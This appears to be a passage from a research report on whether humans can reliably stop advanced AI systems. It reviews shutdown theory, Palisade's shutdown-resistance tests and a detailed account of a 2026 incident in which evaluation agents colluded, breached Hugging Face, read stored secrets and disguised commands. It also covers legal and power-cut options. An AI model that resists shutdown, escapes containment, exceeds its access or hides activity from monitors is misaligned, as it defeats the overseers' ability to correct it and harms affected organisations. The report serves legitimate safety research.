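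The theorems do not prove that a useful agent with a working off switch is impossible. Thornley treats their conditions as a list of places to look for a solution, since any solution must violate at least one. He admits that on a cursory look he found no condition that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate and that would clearly help if violated.

Thorstad thinks the condition about tampering is the weak one. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request would be evidence that continuing may be dangerous, much as the human's choice is evidence in the off-switch game. An agent that gives weight to human wishes would also not be indifferent between complying and tampering.

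Thorstad argues that anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe has to show why an agent would ignore an emphatic warning. That seems fair for a debate about existential risk. In a feasibility study, though, anyone who wants to rely on the off switch would have to show that the agent complies.

Thornley has since worked on a possible solution. In 2026 he, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths, which removes the reason to prolong their own operation. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In an example Thorstad gives, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and gives it time to collect both coins. A conventional agent learns to press the button, while an agent of the new kind chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many extra coins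 the long one offers. A feasibility study would have to measure this loss of performance, which Thorstad calls a safety tax, because an override mechanism that made an agent useless would be unacceptable.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores a stranger approach, in which the AI system's main goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work. Developers would keep the system in a computing environment just weak enough that any dangerous ability would let it escape, and put a shutdown button just outside. A system that could escape would then press the button and stop.

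Conitzer lists ways this could go wrong. For instance, the system might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or its developers might respond to each unwanted shutdown by making escape harder. He does not expect a general proof that adding the shutdown goal does no harm, because a powerful system that shuts itself down might have turned out to be beneficial if it had stayed on. He also observes that designs that leave the decision to humans require people who can tell when to shut the system down and who will do it despite the benefits of keeping it running.

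### Arguments that control is impossible

Some researchers believe that theory has already ruled out human control of the most advanced AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base their argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

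Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people cannot contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than the best human minds. They assume that such a system could run any program and that its possible actions include at least one that harms people. Their proof supposes that a checker could correctly determine whether any program will harm people. For any harmless program T, someone could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether T ever stops. Turing showed that nothing can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

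The proof works, but it rules out only a procedure that decides this for every program. By the same reasoning, no checker can determine for every Python program whether it will delete the user's files, but people still check particular Python programs and stop them while they are running. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result does not rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer for some programs.

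Particular cases of a problem can be settled even when no general procedure can solve it, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since shown. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before it stops, and no general procedure can identify all busy beavers. When they wrote, people believed that about 40 programs of one small size never stopped, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every case of that size with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

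Their definition of containment is also stricter than an off switch requires, because a control strategy must block a program when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. Without the second requirement, the task is easy in principle. A timer that cuts a computer's power after an hour will stop every program on it without predicting anything. This wastes useful work, and a program could do terrible damage or copy itself elsewhere within the hour. Those are serious problems of lost work, speed and access, but they don't arise from the halting problem.

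Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that these methods would not work for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the whole world. They are probably right about the AI system itself, but an override mechanism can be much simpler than the system it stops. Engineers may be able to verify a relay and a timer even if they can never verify the model that the relay switches off. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety, and that computability theory cannot settle whether they could do the same with a superintelligence.

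*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider) defines complete control as being able to predict all of an AI system's actions and having it adhere totally to safety requirements. A bank lacks that kind of control over its staff but can still cancel an employee's pass. Similarly, people might be able to override an AI system without controlling it completely.

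Other people tend to drop the qualification when they retell the argument. *Limits to the controllability of AGI* summarizes the same paper as showing that humans cannot control a self-improving general AI. Yampolskiy also observes that nobody has formally established that such systems can be controlled. This claim is more modest and better supported, and it is a reason to investigate.

### The Limits to Control workshop

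Some people who work on these arguments have called for that investigation. Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* announced a three-day meeting in June 2025 at the University of Louisville, where Yampolskiy works. The organisers described the idea that people can keep enough control over increasingly autonomous AI as a hypothesis "calling for serious investigation". They asked what limits a control mechanism's capacity to track and correct an AI system's effects, and whether control stays stable or eventually fails.

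Horizon Omega planned talks and whiteboard discussions, with no tests of whether anyone could stop a working AI agent. The programme included a talk by Anders Sandberg on whether any of the theoretical limits "actually tell us anything" and a session by Thibaud Veron on toy models of how control behaves over time. The organisers hoped that finding the limits of controllability would show which directions in control research are viable. They mainly invited people who study those limits, so the meeting was not a neutral panel.

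### What theory leaves to experiment

The theorems do suggest what to test. In the off-switch game, the robot stops deferring once it is less likely to be wrong than its supervisor. A team could test whether a real model does the same by giving it tasks on which its confidence varies, issuing stop orders with a known error rate, and checking whether compliance drops at that point. If the model complied regardless, it would be easier to stop than the robot in the game.

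The disagreement between Thornley and Thorstad also suggests comparing how an agent reacts to an unexplained shutdown notice and to a request with reasons, as early experiments on shutdown resistance have begun to do. To extend Orseau and Armstrong's work, researchers could train two copies of an agent, interrupt only one during training, and count how often each later avoids a stop. This would be particularly informative for the policy-search methods that the theorem leaves open.

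Any such test should record separately whether the agent complies and whether the activity ends, because work the agent has delegated can continue after it obeys. *Human Control* (2023) gives a mathematical definition of the shutdown problem that separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown of the system and any subagents.

Theory can also indicate when old results are no longer reliable. In these models, a machine has more reason to interfere with its off switch if it becomes more patient or more certain of its judgement, and it may have more reason if it knows things its supervisors do not. Developers are likely to want all three traits in a better product.

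## What tests, incidents and legal studies show about stopping AI systems

Researchers have tested whether models obey a shutdown notice, companies have had to halt agents that acted in unintended ways, and legal scholars have asked who may order a halt. Almost nobody gathered this evidence to measure whether humans can reliably override AI, so a study would have to put together its starting point from these separate sources.

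### Do models obey a shutdown notice?

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known tests in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues gave models simple maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request would run a script to shut the model down. According to Thorstad, the team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

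The team ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models hardly ever interfered with shutdown, while the worst result was interference in 97% of trials, under instructions that explicitly told the model not to interfere. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. That is awkward because an operator would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

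Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. The models had been asked to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not told which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added an instruction that shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, the models they tested stopped resisting.

This is convincing evidence that those models were not trying to survive. It is less reassuring about whether humans can override AI systems, since operators will not always think to write the extra sentence. In Palisade's later trials, some models still interfered even with clearer instructions. The tests are probably best read as measuring how far an operator can rely on an instruction alone.

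Thorstad points out that most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also doubts that the tests show much about situations where both the request to stop and the reasons for it are clear. A maths quiz gives a model no sign that carrying on would hurt anyone. A new test could add one, for example by stating in the notice that the model's program is deleting patient records.

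Clear orders can fail outside the laboratory too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes how an AI agent bulk-deleted the emails of its user, Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave. She had told it not to act without her approval, and it ignored her repeated orders to stop, so she cut it off. One anecdote can't establish a failure rate, but in this case the order to stop failed and the cut-off worked. Palisade's tests combined the two, because the model could reach the shutdown script.

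### How people stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of people having to stop a large group of advanced agents. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It had tried to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

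OpenAI had intervened once before the attack began. Its on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and the agents' sustained heavy activity crashed an internal software service late on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and revoked the passwords and keys that gave the agents access. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

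The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the agents found another. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet realize how significant the agents' communication was. The halt worked, but the company restarted the activity before it understood what had gone wrong.

On 11 July, agents extracted information from one of Hugging Face's production machines, and within a day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI tools did much of the work of detecting and analysing the intrusion. The blogger Dubach reports that the company cut off access on 13 July.

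*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction in which Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dating from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. That averages one action every 22 seconds. At that pace, a team that took 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm was real would have let through about 80 more actions.

It is not entirely clear what ended the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that messages between agents fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. Hugging Face's action presumably ended the agents' access to its systems, but part of the decline in activity had come earlier.

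Hugging Face could defend its own machines, but it did not know who was running the agents and so could not halt them. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach after an alarm on 19 July, when agents running on a different unreleased model were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agents had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. After the alarm and before the first runs were halted, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI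 announced its role on 21 July, five days after the original disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Interval | Dates (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alert to first intervention | 27 June to 5 July | 8 days |
| Evaluations resumed to agents back on the internet | 7 to 8 July | about a day at most |
| First information taken from a Hugging Face production machine to last recovered action | 11 July, 04:38, to 13 July, 14:14 | about 58 hours |
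| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of the link | 16 to 20 July | 4 days |
| Alert at OpenAI to first halted runs | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Research models reported shut down to shutdown of one more version | 23 to 29 July | 6 days |

The last row concerns how people confirm that a system has stopped. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down, but they later found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the machines and had strong reason to search thoroughly. A company searching for copies on other people's machines would probably do worse.

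Most of the lost time was spent noticing the activity, judging how serious it was and working out whose agents were responsible. The episode is much less informative about stopping agents that resist, because OpenAI found little evidence that these agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Their target was the automated scorer that graded their work.

The agents did tamper with records, though. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements may be true if they concern different records, but an independent party should check, because staff rely on logs to decide whether to stop an agent.

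METR's investigation could not settle such questions. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response or the attack on the company's infrastructure. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the 5 hours and 34 minutes, which would matter most to a feasibility study.

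OpenAI now believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company is judging with hindsight. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they failed to act on an alert on 27 June.

### Was it only bad engineering?

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, regards incidents of this kind as engineering failures, much as Gary McGraw does. Much of OpenAI's report supports this view. Many of the research workloads shared a single credential for the internal service. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The attack might never have happened if the workloads had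 used separate credentials and the tasks had been solvable.

But the models' training contributed too. OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded a model for probing parts of its environment that it had no legitimate reason to access, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model. The test environment's poor security gave the agents the opportunity to attack, but it does not explain why some of them, according to METR, joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

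The disagreement affects how much testing would have to be repeated for each new model. If weak engineering were the whole problem, one test of a well-built off switch might be enough. But OpenAI advises assuming that models may find unknown vulnerabilities and attack the controls. LeCun would presumably still call defending against this engineering, but a switch that worked on one model might need testing again on the next.

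### Cutting the power

If the people running an agent cannot or will not stop it, somebody else could cut its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law.

They treat a power cut as the last of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

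| Response | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
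| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | One connection is overlooked, or the legal powers do not fit |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. If civilisation were threatened, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In their hypothetical example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent gives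 it false logs.

Colgan and colleagues count five ways an order to cut the power could go wrong, even here. Officials might be unable to find the hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than the well-known training centres. Backup generators could also keep a data centre running, as they did in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Much of the remaining difficulty is legal and institutional. If a private firm refuses to act, Colgan and colleagues expect the realistic option to be going to court, with cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best.

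They add that the earlier responses would not fail independently. A capable system could deceive or coerce the people who might order a shutdown, falsify their monitoring and compromise the computers that would carry out the order. It would be trying to make these responses fail together, even if the failures looked like bad luck. Two off switches are less reliable than they appear for a similar reason, since one cause can disable both.

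The white paper diagnoses problems in American law and institutions and does not cover international coordination. It also excludes agents that could re-establish themselves elsewhere before anyone issued a shutdown order. Cutting the power would probably not stop such agents. Some of the paper's concerns would be easy to test. A willing data centre could disconnect from the grid during a quiet period and record how long its machines kept running. It would be harder to find out how quickly a judge would order an unwilling data centre to shut down, though a mock hearing would give some idea.

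Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism seems fair for power cuts, but Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about most of the harm AI has caused so far.

### Who had the authority to stop past systems?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines what stopped the AI system in each of 1,213 incidents and, if nothing did, what could have. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Perez started with 1,400 entries and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

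In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For instance, in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. This counts as an incident with no stop. The recorded rate of stopping is low partly because people rarely report a harm that somebody quietly prevented.

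In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a usable means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which Perez identifies as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Lack of authority therefore accounts for about 80% of those 632 cases and 52% of all 972.

His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias. Switching it off would have been technically trivial, but no one did, including the courts that heard challenges to it.

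Institutions also made most of the 241 stops that did happen. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

For AI agents, however, the pattern reverses. Perez counts 35 agentic incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of them the technology was missing. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. His main finding is therefore mostly about deepfakes, biased software and misinformation. The evidence most relevant to a feasibility study comes from a handful of cases.

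### How far to trust the coding

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify every incident using definitions he had fixed beforehand. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second.

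Perez notes that kappa can look too low when most cases fall into one category, and 80% of these incidents involved no stop. That is a reasonable defence of the 0.46, but it helps less with the 0.32, because the feasibility judgements were spread more evenly. A stop was available and used in about 240 incidents, available but unused in about 340, and possible but absent in about 630.

He resolved disagreements by rules he had set before applying them to the whole collection, and judged contested cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them. Two models can evidently make the same mistake, though probably less often in ordinary cases.

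The division into legal and technical gaps is the weakest part of the study, because there is no figure for how often the two models agreed on it. Perez also decided in advance to code harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, although he noted in his coding definitions that reliably screening such content before publication is not technically feasible. He acknowledges that someone who gave this more weight would classify many of these cases as technical. The legal share could then be much lower.

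He also found no incident among the 1,213 in which a stop was impossible even in principle. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a stop counted as possible even if it needed technology that nobody had yet built.

Perez found only two cases of a system resisting interruption, and neither is a good example. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Cruise said the car was looking for a safer place to pull over. If that is true, the car did roughly what McDermid would want. In 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting remarks about South African politics into unrelated answers. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, so a person may well have caused the behaviour. Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which predates the attack on Hugging Face by two months.

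### Laws that require or order a stop

Perez also reviewed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement that people be able to stop a system. None fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but does not specify who is accountable if nobody uses it in time.

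A government can stop a model quickly if the company complies. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until 1 July. Americans lost access even though the order did not cover them, and a feasibility study should count that among the order's harms.

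It is harder to confirm that a company has obeyed when a court or agency orders it to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Perez points out that outsiders cannot readily verify a deletion, because a company can copy a model quickly and further training can make the copy hard to recognise.

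### What nobody has measured

Stops usually worked when an operator controlled the machines and decided to act. Yue cut off her agent, OpenAI ended its evaluation runs and Anthropic withdrew its models. Delays happened because people did not notice a problem, did not think it was serious or did not know whose system it was. Perez's 340 unused stops are consistent with this, although most did not involve agents. Palisade's tests indicate that a stop is less reliable when it depends on the model's obedience or when the model can interfere with it.

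None of these people faced a capable agent that was trying to avoid being stopped. Scribner reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. The closest evidence comes from models answering maths questions in 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. No one has published how often attempts to halt an agent and the work it has delegated fail, even on its operator's own machines.

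Researchers could begin to close these gaps by combining the existing designs. They could put a few hundred agents on a closed network, give them tasks they would have to abandon, and place the off switch first within the agents' reach and then outside it. OpenAI is developing tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once. If it let outsiders time these tools in unannounced drills, researchers could compare the result with the 5 hours and 34 minutes its staff needed in July.

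## Who has asked for such research, and what they asked for

Since 2023, scientists, governments and AI companies have issued several calls that come close to requesting an international study of override. How close each call comes depends on whether it proposes research or only rules and promises, whether several countries would do the work or share the results, and whether the subject is stopping, replacing or correcting a running system. It also depends on whether the authors accept that this might be impossible, because anyone who assumes a shutdown mechanism will work has little reason to fund tests of it.

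### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. In October 2023, Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first one at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Stuart Russell and Tsinghua University's Ya-Qin Zhang. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, including Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, two of the researchers who devised the off-switch game.

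They wanted governments to set red lines that no AI system may cross, and to require that any system that crossed one be terminated immediately, along with all its copies. They also asked governments to work together to build and preserve the capacity to do this.

Stopping every copy is the hardest kind of override. The Ditchley signatories set no failure rate or time limit, and they did not ask anyone to find out whether such a shutdown was possible. They recommended compulsory registration of the most capable models, including open-source copies and derivatives, which would at least help the authorities find some of them.

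Their request for research was more general. They called for a global network of institutions working on AI safety and governance, and for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also wanted government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. The signatories did not commit any money themselves.

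At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines under which nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. A system without these abilities would be much easier to stop, so the red lines would reduce the need for a powerful override. But somebody would still have to notice a violation and shut the system down, and the proposals do not settle whether anyone could.

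The scientists came closest to asking for a feasibility study at the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024. They warned that losing control of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity and that the science needed to control it did not yet exist. At Ditchley they had asked governments to preserve the ability to shut AI down, but the Venice wording implies that nobody yet knew how to guarantee that ability.

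They proposed that national authorities make agreements to prepare for AI emergencies, and that developers give stronger assurances of safety before releasing their most capable models. They also wanted independent research on verification, so that states could check safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. Governments, companies and philanthropists would pay for this through international funds, which would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development.

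Such research could check, for example, a company's claim that it can halt a named model within five minutes. The Venice signatories were concerned with control in general, though, so citing them as supporters of override research goes beyond what they said.

The dialogue in Shanghai, from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception by AI systems. The participants concluded that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They called for rigorous testing before release and monitoring afterwards, red lines that an international body could help to verify, and systems that are safe by design. Verifying a red line against resisting shutdown would require a reliable test for resistance, and Palisade Research's quiz experiments that year show how much the result can depend on the wording of an instruction.

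### Hinton's proposal in Shanghai

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, took part in the Shanghai dialogue. The day after it ended, he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the same city and proposed that countries each research how to keep AI from taking over and share their findings. He thinks they could share this research without helping rivals build more intelligent AI, because the methods for making AI benevolent may be largely separate from those for making it intelligent.

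Hinton favours benevolence because he doubts that off switches will work on systems much more intelligent than people. Like Russell, he expects such a system to have reasons to keep running and to gain control, whatever its goal. He thinks it could persuade the person in charge not to use the switch, about as easily as an adult persuades a three-year-old. He compares humanity to the owner of a tiger cub, who can either get rid of it or make sure that it never wants to kill him when it grows up. Hinton does not believe the world will get rid of AI, so he wants researchers to work on what it will want.

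In August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said a baby and its mother were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

A study that tested only switches would miss Hinton's point, because a relay that worked in 3,000 out of 3,000 drills would still be useless if the AI persuaded the engineer not to use it. In a small precedent from 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, played a confined AI in two text conversations and both times persuaded the person guarding him to let him out. He never published the conversations, so nobody can check how he did it.

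Researchers could measure how persuasion affects an override by giving volunteers a stop button and a written rule for when to press it, then letting an agent argue with half of them. If 20% of that half failed to press the button when the rule required it, compared with 2% of the others, the agent's arguments would have raised the failure rate tenfold. A timer that cuts the power automatically would remove this weakness, but people would still decide whether to install it and when to switch the machine back on.

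Benevolence is much harder to check than a halt. An operator can see whether a process has ended, but a model that behaves kindly in tests may have recognised that it was being tested. A benevolent machine could also be difficult to override, like the robot in the off-switch game once it is sure enough of its own judgement. Hinton's programme could therefore succeed and still leave people unable to stop the systems it produced. That outcome would be unacceptable to someone who wants proof that people can still override AI, though Hinton would presumably accept it, since he expects people to lose that ability anyway.

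### The Singapore Consensus

The most detailed treatment of override as a research problem came from a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research priorities on which the participants broadly agreed. Casper and colleagues produced the 2026 edition.

An eight-member committee wrote the first draft, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, which 33 governments backed, and on research agendas from bodies including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and staff of the British,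 Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. They all took part as individuals, so the agreement does not bind their employers.

Song and colleagues write that shutting a system down is difficult even when it does not resist, because it may be distributed over many machines, and because another system has to take over if it is doing something critical, such as driving a car. They regard building reliable off switches and fitting them into real systems as the main challenge. They treat systems that actively prevent their own shutdown separately, with corrigibility and containment. This division is sensible because engineers can make progress on distributed shutdown now, before there is a theory of what goals advanced AI will have.

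Song and colleagues use "override protocols" to mean only procedures that replace a harmful system or its output with a safe one. They describe these as a final failsafe and say the main difficulty is balancing safety against efficiency. If a person has to approve every important decision, the system is slower, and its owner has a reason to ask for fewer approvals. Song and colleagues also want researchers to develop a numerical measure of meaningful human control over a system.

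Such a number would be useful, but it could easily mislead. Suppose two systems both score 93% because people fail to stop each one in seven of 100 drills. In one case, a relay sticks, and replacing it will fix the problem. In the other, the staff don't notice that anything is wrong, and the score will probably fall further once the system learns to hide its activity. A study would have to report the cause of each failure along with the overall score.

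Song and colleagues want research on how to isolate compromised parts of a system while its critical functions continue, and on how to verify that an emergency procedure will withstand both human error and increasingly capable AI. They also suggest that chips could block or halt computing jobs that fail an authentication check, and that such chips might help countries verify compliance with an international agreement. They see the engineering as the main obstacle. Their suggestion resembles Nitzberg's idea of chips that stop working without regular permission.

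The agenda comes closest to proposing a feasibility study in a different part, on assessing the risk of loss of control. There, Song and colleagues recommend trying to quantify how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed. As an example, they cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on weaker AI systems that oversee stronger ones, in which the two sides competed in simple games. Engels's team estimated that against an opponent 400 points stronger on a scale like the one for chess ratings, oversight would succeed in about 52% of debates, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games. The games are artificial, and the overseers were AI systems, not people, but the work produced success rates under stated conditions. Nobody has yet published such a rate for halting an agent.

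Several other methods in the agenda would suit override research, although Song and colleagues do not apply them to it:

- In a double-blind evaluation, outside testers cannot see a model's inner workings and the developer does not know which tests they will run. A company could not then prepare its staff for a particular shutdown drill.
- A "model organism" is a simplified AI system with a deliberate fault, much like a laboratory mouse with an induced disease. Researchers could train one to resist shutdown and see whether the switch still worked, so they would not have to wait for a dangerous system to appear.
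- Formal verification could prove that containment software meets a precise specification, even though nobody can yet prove anything so strong about a frontier model.

Song and colleagues treat feasibility as an open question. They expect natural limits on which systems people could control even in principle, because human operators think slowly, miss details and make mistakes. They cite Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, according to which a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the thing it controls. For example, a thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't keep a house cool in a heatwave.

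The law is a better argument against steering an AI system in detail than against stopping it, since cutting the power takes only one action. But if the system can keep running elsewhere, the people trying to stop it need a response for each escape route, so the law applies to stopping it too.

The agenda is incomplete in two ways as a plan for an international study. Song and colleagues hope that rivals will share some results, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety, but they do not propose a joint programme or say who should carry out any item. They also exclude policy research, so they do not cover who has the authority to order a stop, which is the gap Perez found most often.

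### Governments and companies in late 2026

After that summer's incidents, governments began to make calls of their own. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration on 21 September, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories insist that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but they do not ask anyone to investigate whether people can keep control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call.

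Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that twenty-two leaders endorsed the declaration, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The declaration is not binding and does not specify the level of capability at which governments should step in.

French President Emmanuel Macron chaired a meeting on 9 November, held partly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. About 50 people took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), including Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary.

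Official copies of the call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and lists the same companies except Sakana AI. The call remains open to new signatories, so both lists may already be out of date.

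The wording also differs slightly between the host's copy and the Canadian one. The host's copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas where the participants want immediate results. The Canadian copy does not, although both provide for independent evaluation elsewhere.

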